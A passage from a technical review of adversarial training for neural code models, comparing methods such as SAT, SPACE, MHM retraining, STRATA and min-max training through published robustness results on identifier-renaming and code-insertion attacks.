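| Java summarisation | 41.23 / 33.53 | 38.86 / 36.10 | 41.77 / 38.80 |
| Python completion | 57.65 / 54.75 | 57.44 / 57.12 | 58.80 / 57.21 |
| Java clone detection | 69.63 / 68.95 | 69.40 / 69.00 | 69.73 / 69.25 |
| Python summarisation, transformer | 35.37 / 32.31 | 34.23 / 33.34 | 36.39 / 35.53 |

SAT scores best in every row, but often by a small margin. For the transformer, it beats attacking at every batch by 2.2 points on both measures, about a quarter of its advantage with LSTMs. In code completion, its advantage in adversarial F1 is less than 0.1, well within the variation between runs. CLAW's own contribution is also uncertain for the transformer. With ordinary fine-tuning, CLAW's adversarial F1 is 32.31, slightly below ContraCode's 32.86, and Jia and colleagues did not test ContraCode with SAT on this architecture.

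The adversarial scores come from a fairly weak attack. It changes one random site and chooses the word with the older gradient search, the same one used in training. Stronger attacks of the same type did limited further damage. When the attacker could change five sites, CLAWSAT's adversarial F1 on Python summarisation fell from 40.70 to 38.10, while ContraCode with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 28.97 to 25.14. The alternating, smoothed search of Srikant and colleagues would have been a harder test because it also chooses which sites to change.

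### Does the schedule preserve pre-training?

Jia and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can erase what the encoder learned in pre-training, and that attacking at every batch erases too much of it. They think less frequent attacks let the model learn the new task while keeping more of the benefit of pre-training.

Their main evidence is how far fine-tuning moves the encoder's weights, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On summarisation, they found these distances:

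| Fine-tuning | From CLAW | From ContraCode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 207.99 | 218.14 |
| Attack at every batch | 323.41 | 345.36 |
| SAT, τ = 1 | 232.56 | 242.70 |

SAT keeps the weights closer to their pre-trained values than attacking at every batch does, by about 28% for CLAW and 30% for ContraCode. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps them closer still, but on Python it scores 5.5 points lower on clean programs than SAT with CLAW. If staying close to the pre-trained weights were the main reason for high accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning should have done best. Distance is also a crude measure, since a small change to some weights can matter more than a large change to others.

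A more direct test is to check whether pre-training still helps after adversarial fine-tuning. The published scores allow this comparison because Jia and colleagues also trained models without pre-training. The table shows how many points CLAW adds to clean F1 in each case.

| Task | Gain with ordinary fine-tuning | Gain with an attack at every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Python summarisation | 3.2 | −0.1 |
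| Java summarisation | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Python completion | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Java clone detection | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Python summarisation, transformer | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The explanation fits Python summarisation with LSTMs well, since the benefit of pre-training disappears, and it partly fits Java summarisation. In the other three cases, pre-training adds at least as much clean F1 when the trainer attacks every batch as it does with less frequent attacks, so frequent attacks did not erase its benefit there. Adversarial F1 follows a similar pattern for completion and the transformer, but in clone detection the gain shrinks from 4.6 points to 3.2.

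Even the best-fitting case is weaker evidence than it appears. If the second of ContraCode's two published results is correct, the model kept a clean F1 of 35.88 with attacks at every training batch. That is 2.9 points above the adversarially trained model without pre-training, so ContraCode would have kept most of its benefit on clean programs.

### Clean batches and extra updates

Besides changing when attacks are generated, SAT guarantees a full pass over unmodified programs in every epoch, which the baseline may not include. If the baseline trains only on altered programs, as Mądry and colleagues did with images, its lower clean F1 is to be expected. Part of SAT's advantage would then come from a better mix of clean and adversarial programs, whether or not the model had any pre-training to preserve.

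SAT also beats ordinary fine-tuning, which trains only on clean programs, so clean programs alone can't explain its advantage. The number of updates also matters, because at τ = 1 SAT updates the weights twice as often over the same 10 epochs. Training for longer on the same programs might not have helped much, since Jia and colleagues report that 10 epochs were enough for "practical convergence" and they chose the best model on separate validation data. But SAT's extra updates use altered programs, and each method can appear with a different name or inserted statement in every epoch, so the adversarial pass also works as data augmentation.

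Augmentation should help most when training data is scarce, and the results partly fit this. SAT with CLAW improved clean F1 over ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points on Python summarisation, which has about 200,000 training methods, but by only 0.5 on Java summarisation, which has about 500,000. However, the gain on Python completion, which uses the same smaller dataset, was just 1.2 points. On Python summarisation, the LSTM gained 5.5 points and the transformer only 1.0, so the architecture seems to matter at least as much as the amount of data.

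A few more runs would help separate these explanations. Ordinary fine-tuning for 20 epochs would control for the number of updates. Running the same schedule with random words instead of searched ones would show how much of the benefit comes from augmentation. The most useful experiment would be SAT on a model with no pre-training, the untested combination in the Python table. If its clean F1 also rose by several points, preserving pre-training could not be the main reason the schedule works.

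## Cheaper substitutes: perturbing embeddings and retraining on a fixed set

SAT at τ = 1 must still find a new edit for every program in every epoch. Two methods save compute by avoiding this repeated search. Embedding-space training makes small changes to the numbers that represent each name, so the trainer can use PGD much as it would on an image. Fixed-set retraining runs the attack only once. Both make models more robust, but small changes to embeddings don't match the edits a real attacker can make, and a fixed set covers only weaknesses of the original weights.

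### How SPACE perturbs names

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, consider the sketch-based training of Ramakrishnan and colleagues too complicated to be practical. Their method, SPACE, replaces the inner maximisation with

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, E(x)+\delta,\, y)$$

Here E(x) is the table of embeddings for program x, with one row per subtoken, and δ is a table of changes with the same shape. The Frobenius norm ‖δ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ, and ε is its upper bound. This objective is the same as the one for images, with embeddings in place of pixels.

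Perturbing the embedding of every token causes two problems. A small change to the embedding of a keyword such as `return` might alter what the code appears to do, which could make the label wrong. And if each occurrence of a variable gets a different perturbation, the model receives a program in which one variable seems to have several names. SPACE therefore perturbs only the embeddings of identifiers (the names of variables, functions and classes) and applies the same perturbation to every occurrence of a name.

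Li and colleagues illustrate this with a Python function, `is_substring(string_a, string_b)`, which checks whether one string contains another. The tokeniser splits `string_a` into `string`, `_` and `a`, so SPACE keeps a block of three rows for that name. It adds the same block to the name's embeddings in the parameter list and in the function's body. Because `string_b` has a separate block, the embedding of the subtoken `string` can move in different directions in the two names.

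For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. It sets every identifier's block to zero.
2. It adds the blocks to the embeddings and runs the network forward and backward. This produces a gradient for the weights and a gradient for each block.
3. It stores the gradient for the weights, moves each block a distance η in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks any block whose norm exceeds ε.
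4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done them K times, then updates the weights with the average of the K stored gradients.

In symbols, if g_i is the gradient for the block δ_i of identifier i, step 3 is

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_{\|\delta_i\|_F\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_i + \eta\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_F}\right)$$

For example, if ε is 0.5 and a block has a norm of 0.8 after a step, the projection multiplies every entry in the block by 0.625.

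The algorithm allows larger changes than the objective does, because the objective limits the change to the whole program while the algorithm limits each identifier's block separately. A program with four identifiers that each occur three times can therefore change by a total of √12 × ε, or about 3.5ε. This seems reasonable, since an attacker who can rename every variable has more options in a program with more variables.

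SPACE also trains partly on unmodified programs. The blocks start at zero, so the first of the K passes uses the original embeddings and contributes 1/K of the weight update. With K = 3, unmodified programs contribute a third of the update, slightly less than their share of the composite loss in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method.

Each update takes K forward and backward passes instead of one. PGD with K − 1 attack steps would need the same number, but it would train the weights only on the final perturbed input. SPACE uses every pass both to update the perturbation and to train the weights, a technique it borrows from FreeLB, a training method for natural-language models. With K = 3, the trainer computes three gradients per program, compared with ten for the discrete method with k = 1 and a refresh every epoch. SPACE also doesn't build sketches or compare finished programs. It only requires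 a record of which subtokens belong to which identifier, which a parser can produce once before training.

### Clean accuracy and resistance to real renamings

Li and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses information about how values pass between variables. Defect detection is a yes-or-no task. In code search, the model ranks pieces of code by how well they match an English description. The score for code search is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right code always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. In question answering, the model writes an answer about a piece of code, and BLEU measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer.

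| Task and score | Model | Ordinary training | Perturbing all tokens | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, accuracy | CodeBERT | 62.08 | 64.85 | 66.01 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 64.06 | 64.45 | 66.12 |
| Code search, average of six languages | CodeBERT | 69.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.4 |
| Python question answering, BLEU | CodeBERT | 34.86 | 36.15 | 36.47 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 35.95 | 36.57 | 37.03 |

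SPACE improves every score on unmodified programs. Most of the gains are small, and the largest is on defect detection. Li and colleagues call the dataset for that task Defects4J, but the paper they cite for it introduced a different dataset, Devign.

To test robustness, they used MHM and two versions of ALERT to attack the trained GraphCodeBERT defect detectors. ALERT's greedy version chooses the best replacement for one variable at a time, and its genetic version searches for good combinations of replacements. All three attacks substitute real names, so they test whether training on perturbed embeddings helps against changes to actual programs. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

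| Training | Clean accuracy | MHM | ALERT, greedy | ALERT, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06 | 55.17 | 71.89 | 76.95 |
| Data augmentation | 63.47 | 56.24 | 69.91 | 75.91 |
| Random changes to all tokens | 64.41 | 54.89 | 70.69 | 74.75 |
| Searched changes to all tokens | 64.45 | 52.36 | 69.34 | 73.53 |
| Random changes to identifiers | 65.08 | 50.27 | 65.81 | 69.54 |
| SPACE | 66.12 | 44.32 | 61.01 | 65.89 |

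SPACE lowers the success rate of each attack by about 11 points. Random changes to identifiers, with no search, account for 45% to 67% of that reduction and protect better than a gradient search over all tokens. So a large part of the benefit comes from changing the right tokens consistently, and the search for the worst change adds the other four to six points.

The comparison may overstate the value of leaving keywords unperturbed. If the all-token version uses the same ε to limit the total change across the whole program, each name's embedding can change much less than in SPACE. Some of SPACE's advantage would then come from larger changes to names, which are the only tokens these attacks replace.

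The model trained with SPACE is still fragile. Under the genetic version of ALERT, it is right on about 23% of examples, compared with about 15% for ordinary training. These figures are clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct predictions that the attack fails to change. A model that always gave the more common of the two answers would be right at least 50% of the time, even under attack, because renaming could not change its output.

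SPACE does better on code search, though the tests there are easier. One test replaces the arguments of Python functions with `arg_0`, `arg_1` and so on. SPACE raises CodeBERT's score on it from 27.2 to 32.6, and GraphCodeBERT's from 35.2 to 41.3. Another test applies the three kinds of program transformation that did the most damage in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. These lower CodeBERT's average score by 5.5 points after ordinary training, 4.8 after perturbing all tokens and 1.9 after SPACE. For GraphCodeBERT, the drops are 6.6, 4.4 and 2.1 points. But the altered programs are the same for every model, so nobody searched for the edits that would hurt a SPACE-trained model most.

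### Does a perturbed embedding correspond to a real program?

A perturbed embedding almost never corresponds to a real program. The vocabulary has a finite number of subtokens, each with one embedding, and a small step away from one of these embeddings normally gives a vector that matches no subtoken, so no name in a program could produce it.

Real renamings can also fall outside the permitted ball. The embedding of `ttypes`, for example, may be far from that of `array`. A renaming can also change the number of subtokens. When MHM replaced `buffer` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, the program grew longer and everything after the name shifted. A SPACE block always has as many rows as the original name has subtokens, so it cannot represent a change in length.

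The guarantee that comes with a larger permitted set does not apply here, because the renamings an attacker can use are not a subset of the small changes that SPACE allows. Even a perfect search over those changes would not establish how the model handles a real new name.

SPACE can still help, because it makes the loss flatter around each name. Close to the original embedding, the highest loss within the ball is approximately

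$$L(a) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|$$

where a is the current name and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding. Training on this worst case therefore pushes the gradient towards zero. For a new name b with the same number of subtokens, the estimate that a gradient-based attack uses satisfies

$$L(b) \approx L(a) + (e_b-e_a)\cdot g \;\le\; L(a) + \|e_b-e_a\|\,\|g\|$$

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. A smaller gradient reduces the estimated damage from every renaming, including those far outside the ball.

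The estimate is least reliable for distant names. In the earlier invented example, the loss on the way from `total` to `file` followed the curve 0.5 + 0.9s + 0.9s² and reached 2.3. If training removed the initial slope but left the squared term unchanged, the loss with `file` would fall to 1.4, still almost three times the loss with `total`. The attack results are consistent with this, since SPACE makes real renamings less effective but many still work.

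### Searching by trial and retraining once

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, identifies adversarial training through data augmentation as the main emerging defence against altered code. It describes developers automatically obfuscating malicious snippets and adding them to the training data. The obfuscation doesn't need gradients, and the training loop doesn't change.

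Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, introduced the MHM attack and also used it for retraining. MHM stands for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, after a standard method for drawing random samples from a complicated distribution. At each step, the attack picks one of the identifiers declared in the program at random, and then picks a new name at random from a list of candidates that the program doesn't already use. It renames every occurrence and runs the model on the result. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct label for the current program and p′ is the probability after the renaming, MHM accepts the change with probability

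$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1-p'}{1-p}\right\}$$

If p is 0.90, a renaming that lowers it to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.20/0.10 = 2, so MHM always accepts it. A renaming that raises p to 0.95 has a ratio of 0.5, so MHM accepts it half the time. Accepting some renamings that raise p helps the search move on when no single renaming lowers p further but a combination might. The attack stops after a set number of steps, each of which takes one forward pass. It uses only the model's output probabilities, so it also works as a black-box attack.

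Zhang and colleagues tested it on C and C++ programs from an online judge, a website that checks solutions to programming exercises. The dataset has 104 exercises with 500 solutions each, and the task is to predict which exercise a program solves. They used an LSTM and ASTNN, a model that uses the program's syntax tree and was the most accurate for this task at the time.

MHM succeeded on 71.3% of the LSTM's correct predictions and 92.1% of ASTNN's. An attack designed for English text fooled the LSTM more often (92.5%), but only 11.1% of its successful examples were valid programs. It also took several days, while MHM took several hours.

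Some of the weaknesses are easy to understand. One solution used the variable name `sushu`, Chinese for "prime number" written in Latin letters. The name is a strong clue to the exercise, and changing it to `maxindex` made the model answer incorrectly.

For retraining, Zhang and colleagues used MHM to generate 2,000 adversarial examples from the training programs, which enlarged the training set by about 5%. They then trained new models from scratch and ran MHM again on them.

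| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Success of a new MHM attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | 92.9% | 71.3% |
| | With 2,000 adversarial examples | 94.0% | 46.4% |
| ASTNN | Ordinary | 98.2% | 92.1% |
| | With 2,000 adversarial examples | 98.1% | 54.7% |

This is a large improvement for so few examples, and accuracy on unmodified programs barely drops. By the same rough multiplication as for SPACE, the share of programs that ASTNN classifies correctly under attack rises from about 8% to 44%. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time on this task, so these models have learned far more that doesn't depend on names than the defect detectors had.

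Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added examples weaken the link between particular names and particular exercises. If a program that tests for prime numbers sometimes calls its variable `maxindex`, training encourages the model to use the rest of the code. This would explain why a fixed set can protect against names that never appeared in it. However, when they varied the number of added examples between 1,000 and 3,000, accuracy on unmodified programs declined after a certain point, while robustness tended to keep improving.

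Several of the same researchers later developed CARROT, a broader framework that includes an attack that renames identifiers or inserts statements, an estimate of the model's worst-case performance, and adversarial training based on the attack. The separate estimate is useful because a retrained model's score on its old adversarial examples can greatly overstate its worst-case performance.

### STRATA: choosing names by the length of their embeddings

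Unlike MHM, which runs the model once for every name it tries, the *STRATA* attack picks replacement names without running the model. Springer and colleagues noticed that training code2seq hardly changes the embeddings of most subtokens, because most subtokens are rare. About 90% of the embeddings ended up less than 0.05 from their random starting values. The others moved much further and became longer, which suggests that the model relies on them more.

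STRATA picks a local variable at random and renames it with subtokens from the list of those with the longest embeddings. For the model trained on the smallest Java dataset, the best list contained 1,000 of the 71,766 subtokens. Code2seq adds the embeddings of the first five subtokens in a name, so repeating one subtoken has a strong effect. If each embedding has length 1, the sum of five that point in unrelated directions has a length of about √5, or 2.2, while the sum of five copies of the same one has a length of 5.

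An attacker without access to the embeddings can use frequent subtokens instead, since these overlap heavily with the subtokens that have long embeddings, although a few extremely common ones, such as `get` and `set`, have short embeddings. A list made from one model's embeddings also works against other models. Subtokens chosen from the small model's embeddings lowered the largest model's F1 from 60.8 to 37.3, while those chosen from the largest model's own embeddings lowered it to 35.8.

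Using STRATA, Springer and colleagues generated adversarial versions of 20,000 programs within seconds on a 24-core machine without a graphics processor, after less than five minutes of preparation. The gradient-based attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues took several hours on the same machine. The gap would probably be smaller on a graphics processor, which computes gradients much faster, but STRATA would still save almost all the search time.

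To make code2seq more robust, they generated 15 altered versions of each training method and fine-tuned the model on them for one final epoch. They say this takes no more computation than standard training, but an epoch with up to 15 versions of each method could be much longer than an ordinary one. The table shows F1 on methods that have a local variable.

| Test programs | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
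|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.9 | 37.1 |
| New name with one subtoken | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| New name with five subtokens drawn separately | 26.3 | 37.0 |
| New name with one subtoken repeated five times | 21.4 | 36.6 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminates the damage without lowering the clean score. But the test uses the same kinds of names as the training data. STRATA also never looks for the worst name for a particular program, so by the definitions used here it is closer to data augmentation with a well-chosen vocabulary than to a worst-case search. The results don't show whether the fine-tuned model would resist a gradient-based attack.

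Springer and colleagues did run the opposite test, using STRATA to attack a code2seq model trained to resist the gradient-based attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. That training raised F1 from 24.3 to 34.2 under gradient-based renaming, but only from 21.2 to 24.0 under STRATA. Repeating the search during training therefore gave little protection against an attacker who chose names differently. A name made of one word repeated five times may fall outside the permitted set used in that training.

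STRATA could also make min-max training faster. The trainer could rebuild the list of long embeddings before every epoch, since this only requires sorting about 72,000 vectors by length. Springer and colleagues generated their training examples once, so their experiment doesn't show whether refreshing the list would help.

### New weaknesses after retraining

The main objection to fixed-set retraining is that the new model may have weaknesses that the old examples don't cover. Let ℱ(x) be the stored versions of program x, all of which belong to the permitted set. For any weights w,

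$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{F}(x)} L(w,x',y) \;\le\; \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}^k} L(w,q(x),y)$$

Retraining lowers the left side. The right side, which determines what a new attack can do, may fall much less or even rise.

When Zhang and colleagues ran new attacks on their retrained models, about half still succeeded. Testing on old adversarial examples, as Yang and colleagues did with CodeBERT, is therefore a poor measure of the remaining risk.

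Yefet and colleagues found that a single pass of adversarial fine-tuning protected code2vec far less against new renaming attacks than adversarial training that repeated the search. This is the most direct evidence that repeating the search matters, because the comparison used the same model and attack for both methods. But the methods also differ in how long the model trains on altered programs, which could explain some of the gap.

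One remedy is to repeat the process by attacking the retrained model, adding the new examples and training again. This would work if the search always found the worst edit and retraining always brought the loss on every stored program below some threshold. Each round would then either find a program that isn't yet in the set or establish that none exceeds the threshold, and the process would have to end because each program has a finite number of permitted versions. Neither condition holds in practice, and a round can take days. Min-max training follows the same idea but updates the model continuously instead of starting again after each attack.

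Part of the underlying theory is also simpler for code than for images, because the number of possible edits is finite. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights and one edited program has a strictly higher loss than all the others, that program remains the worst after a small enough change to the weights. A small enough step that lowers its loss therefore lowers the worst-case loss too. The argument can fail when two programs tie for the worst, since a step that lowers the loss on one may raise it on the other. It also fails if training uses a program that isn't the worst. Gradient-based renaming usually returns such a program, and any stored example eventually becomes one.

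In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, Gao, Wang and Wang (2023) developed a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against attacks made of program transformations, and used it to motivate a simple training procedure. This procedure improved the robustness of every model they tested, by a wider margin than the alternatives, against both the best existing attacks and a new one they designed. The new attack did significantly more damage than earlier ones, even to models with defences, so a defence that looks strong against MHM or ALERT may still have weaknesses that those attacks miss.

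## How much robustness the training buys, and where it is not enough

The fullest measurement of how much robustness min-max training adds comes from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who trained seq2seq and code2seq in four ways on four datasets and ran a new attack against each of the 32 resulting models. Min-max training gave the highest F1 under their one-change gradient attack in all eight combinations of architecture and dataset. Its gain over normal training ranged from 2.8 to 16.0 points. On a different task, Bielik and Vechev found a network that gained almost nothing.

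### The main experiment

Two of the datasets contain Java methods (Java-small, published with code2seq, and one from CodeSearchNet), and two contain Python functions (Py150 and another from CodeSearchNet). Each dataset has 150,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples.

The four kinds of training differ in how much they search. Normal training uses only the original programs. Augmentation pairs each program with one random variant, drawn before training begins. Training with random holes follows the min-max procedure and chooses the most damaging transformation for each batch, but fills the holes with random words. Training with searched holes is the full method, which uses gradients to choose the words.

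The table gives clean F1 followed by adversarial F1. The attacker can make only one change. It tries all eight transformations and uses gradients to pick the words.

| Model | Dataset | Normal | Augmentation | Random holes | Searched holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Java-small | 37.8 / 23.3 | 38.8 / 27.8 | 40.0 / 27.5 | 40.7 / 32.0 |
| | CodeSearchNet Java | 32.3 / 17.2 | 32.6 / 21.4 | 38.1 / 30.1 | 37.8 / 32.8 |
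| | CodeSearchNet Python | 28.9 / 16.2 | 29.8 / 20.9 | 36.6 / 29.8 | 36.2 / 32.2 |
| | Py150 | 34.3 / 22.0 | 33.7 / 24.0 | 41.8 / 33.4 | 41.8 / 37.1 |
| code2seq | Java-small | 41.4 / 24.6 | 42.3 / 23.4 | 42.3 / 28.1 | 43.6 / 31.6 |
| | CodeSearchNet Java | 39.2 / 19.6 | 39.4 / 19.7 | 40.0 / 23.5 | 40.6 / 27.5 |
| | CodeSearchNet Python | 37.4 / 21.0 | 36.8 / 20.8 | 37.6 / 22.5 | 37.3 / 23.8 |
| | Py150 | 39.7 / 23.7 | 39.7 / 24.4 | 40.0 / 26.6 | 40.2 / 29.5 |

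For seq2seq on CodeSearchNet Python, adversarial F1 rises from 16.2 to 20.9 with augmentation, to 29.8 with random holes and to 32.2 with searched holes. Training with random holes, which doesn't use a gradient to choose words, therefore achieves 13.6 of the 16.0 points gained. The next table averages these gains over the four datasets.

| Points added to adversarial F1 | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
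| Augmentation, compared with normal training | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| Random holes, compared with augmentation | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| Searched holes, compared with random holes | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 5.9 |

The gradient search for words accounts for about a quarter of seq2seq's gain and half of code2seq's. Training with random holes (the middle row) still does a coarse search over the eight transformations, and it gives the altered program more weight in the loss than augmentation does. It also presumably draws new words as training goes on, while augmentation reuses one variant throughout. The rest of the gain therefore can't be credited to more varied data alone. Training on a fresh random edit in every epoch, with no selection, would separate the effect of the coarse search from that of the variety, but the experiment has no such model.

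Training on searched words helps mainly against an attacker who also searches for words. Against an attacker who picks words at random, the two min-max variants of seq2seq score almost the same on CodeSearchNet Python, 33.3 and 33.5.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues write in the abstract of the version published in 2022 that robust training beat augmentation in every evaluation. Their 2020 results include a few exceptions, all for seq2seq on Java-small. Augmentation scored 27.8 there against 27.5 for training with random holes, and 31.7 against 31.3 for the full method under an attack with five random changes. Each score apparently comes from one trained model, so gaps this small are weak evidence about which method is better.

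### Better models and smaller drops

F1 under attack can rise because attacks do less damage or because the model has become better at the task. Both happened for seq2seq. On CodeSearchNet Python, min-max training raised clean F1 by 7.3 points and reduced the drop under attack by 8.7 points, from 12.7 to 4.0. On three of the four datasets, the min-max model scored higher under attack than the normal model did on unmodified programs.

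| Dataset | seq2seq: clean gain | seq2seq: smaller drop | code2seq: clean gain | code2seq: smaller drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 2.9 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | 5.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| CodeSearchNet Python | 7.3 | 8.7 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| Py150 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 5.3 |

On average, 5.8 points of seq2seq's 13.9-point gain come from better predictions on clean programs. The gradient search does not explain this part, since random holes raised clean F1 by about as much. The other 8.1 points are robustness in the stricter sense, meaning that the model loses less F1 when a program is changed. That improvement is substantial, but the trained seq2seq models still lose 4 to 9 points to a single change, and the trained code2seq models lose 11 to 14.

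The attack used in testing is also the one-step search used in training. A stronger attack would probably find more failures, although results from Srikant and colleagues suggest that some protection would remain.

### Training on one change, facing five

A real attacker can make more than the single change used in training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore attacked the same models with sequences of five transformations, again using gradients to choose the words. The table shows the resulting adversarial F1.

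| Dataset | seq2seq, normal | seq2seq, min-max | code2seq, normal | code2seq, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 11.5 | 26.3 | 15.5 | 27.3 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | 9.8 | 29.7 | 12.1 | 22.0 |
| CodeSearchNet Python | 10.4 | 29.4 | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| Py150 | 16.5 | 33.4 | 18.2 | 25.1 |

On CodeSearchNet Java, the normally trained seq2seq model keeps 30% of its clean score and the min-max model keeps 79%. On the same test, training with random holes reaches 25.1 and augmentation reaches 15.6. The gradient search therefore adds 4.6 points over random holes here, compared with 2.7 against one change.

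Averaged over the datasets, min-max training cuts seq2seq's drop under five changes from 21.3 points to 9.4 (a 56% reduction) and code2seq's from 24.1 to 16.7 (31%). The reductions against a single change are similar, at 59% and 28%. The protection learned from single changes therefore carries over to combinations with little loss, which is useful because training on single changes (k = 1) is the shortcut that saves the most computation. One plausible reason for the carryover is that most of the damage comes from misleading words. A model that has learned to discount a strange word in a print statement or a `catch` clause can do so when both appear in one program.

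The five-change attack is weaker than its name suggests. It tries only ten randomly sampled sequences out of the 32,768 that are possible, a limit that Ramakrishnan and colleagues set to keep the evaluation under 24 hours on four V100 processors. They checked how much this matters for the min-max seq2seq model on CodeSearchNet Java:

| Sequences tried | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
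| Adversarial F1 | 29.7 | 28.5 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 27.4 |

The curve flattens quickly, and they conclude that the attack saturates. That is fair for ordinary sequences, but the curve is weak evidence about rare ones. If one sequence in a thousand were far more damaging for some program, 50 random draws would have about a 5% chance of including it. The attack also tries only one way of filling each sequence's holes. The 29.7 is therefore an optimistic figure for the worst case at k = 5. The normal model's 9.8 is optimistic too, and the 20-point gap between them is too large for a few missed sequences to explain.

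### New datasets and a new language

Jordan Henkel, one of the two lead authors, extended the experiment to data from other sources in *Learning from Code and Non-Code Artifacts* (2022). Henkel took models trained on one dataset and tested them, without any attack, on the other dataset in the same language. Min-max training did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and Henkel treats this as evidence that robust training helps a model generalise.

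The gains look less special when compared with those on the original test sets. The table shows how many points min-max training added to clean F1 in each case.

| Trained on | seq2seq: same dataset | seq2seq: other dataset | code2seq: same dataset | code2seq: other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| CodeSearchNet Python | 7.3 | 2.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
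| Py150 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

For code2seq the two columns are nearly identical. For seq2seq they differ from row to row but have similar averages, 5.8 and 5.5. The simplest reading is that min-max training produced better models, which stayed better on other datasets. That helps anyone who plans to run a model on unfamiliar code, but it isn't evidence of a separate effect on adaptation. The largest gain, 12.0 points, also starts from an oddly low baseline. The normal seq2seq model trained on Py150 scored only 20.0 on CodeSearchNet Python, less than the 22.2 of a model trained on Java.

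Henkel also tested seq2seq across languages, but not code2seq, because a code2seq model trained on one language cannot be applied directly to another. When models were transferred from Python to Java, min-max training raised F1 by 1.7 to 6.9 points in all four pairings. From Java to Python, it lowered F1 by about 3 points on average, which Henkel calls perplexing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Normal | Min-max |
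|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | CodeSearchNet Python | 19.4 | 22.2 |
| Java-small | Py150 | 21.9 | 22.7 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | CodeSearchNet Python | 22.2 | 16.4 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | Py150 | 23.8 | 14.5 |

Min-max training did better in six of the eight pairings across languages. Both failures came from the model trained on CodeSearchNet Java, while the Java-small model improved on both Python datasets. The failures may therefore reflect one unlucky training run more than the move from Java to Python. Repeating that run with different random seeds would test this explanation.

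### Why code2seq gains less

Before robust training, code2seq scores higher than seq2seq on all four datasets, both on clean programs and under the gradient-based attacks. After robust training, seq2seq scores higher under the one-change attack on all four, by 8.4 points on CodeSearchNet Python. Henkel had expected code2seq, which was designed for code, to do better on every task, and calls the result an inversion of that hypothesis.

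Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture an explanation based on AST paths, which a small example illustrates. Suppose a method's tree has 30 leaves and one variable occupies 4 of them. Renaming the variable changes 13% of the leaves. But each path joins two leaves, and 110 of the 435 possible pairs include at least one of the four, so the renaming changes 25% of the paths. If code2seq samples its 200 paths evenly, about 50 of them change.

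Insertions also harm code2seq by displacing some of the paths it would otherwise sample. A print statement in Java adds about four leaves, which then appear in 22% of all leaf pairs. Since the sample stays at 200 paths, paths involving the new leaves replace about 45 that described the original method. Seq2seq still receives every original token. This difference fits the result for single transformations, where a print statement hurt code2seq more than seq2seq.

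However, the conjecture has to explain only part of the gap. The two models' gains in adversarial F1 differ by 8.0 points on average, but 4.8 of these arise because seq2seq improved so much on clean programs, and only the other 3.2 concern resistance to attacks. A weakness built into AST paths should also show up on every dataset, but the gap nearly disappears on Java-small, where the full gains are 8.7 and 7.0 points and code2seq even comes out ahead under five changes.

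The training schedules also differ. Ramakrishnan and colleagues refreshed the adversarial examples after every epoch for seq2seq but after every second epoch for code2seq, which trains for twice as long. Code2seq therefore spent more time training on examples generated against an earlier version of the model. Nobody has tested whether the schedule or the paths explain the remaining difference.

Recent work on compiled programs supports the idea that which edits hurt a model depends on its input. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Uhm and colleagues (2026) tested six models that predict whether two compiled functions do the same thing. They applied eight kinds of behaviour-preserving transformation to 620 programs, producing 9,565 altered versions. In these tests they mainly measured recall, the share of truly matching pairs that a model recognises.

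The results depend strongly on the combination of model and edit. BinShot takes a function as a sequence of instructions, and its recall fell from 0.972 to 0.036 when Uhm and colleagues changed the order of the instruction blocks in the file. Genius and Gemini use a graph of which block can run after which. Reordering the file does not change that graph, so each model's recall fell by less than 0.05. The ranking reversed when the transformation rewrote the control flow, routing every block through one large switch statement. Recall fell from 0.952 to about 0.28 for Genius and from 0.905 to about 0.29 for Gemini, while BinShot's recall fell comparatively little.

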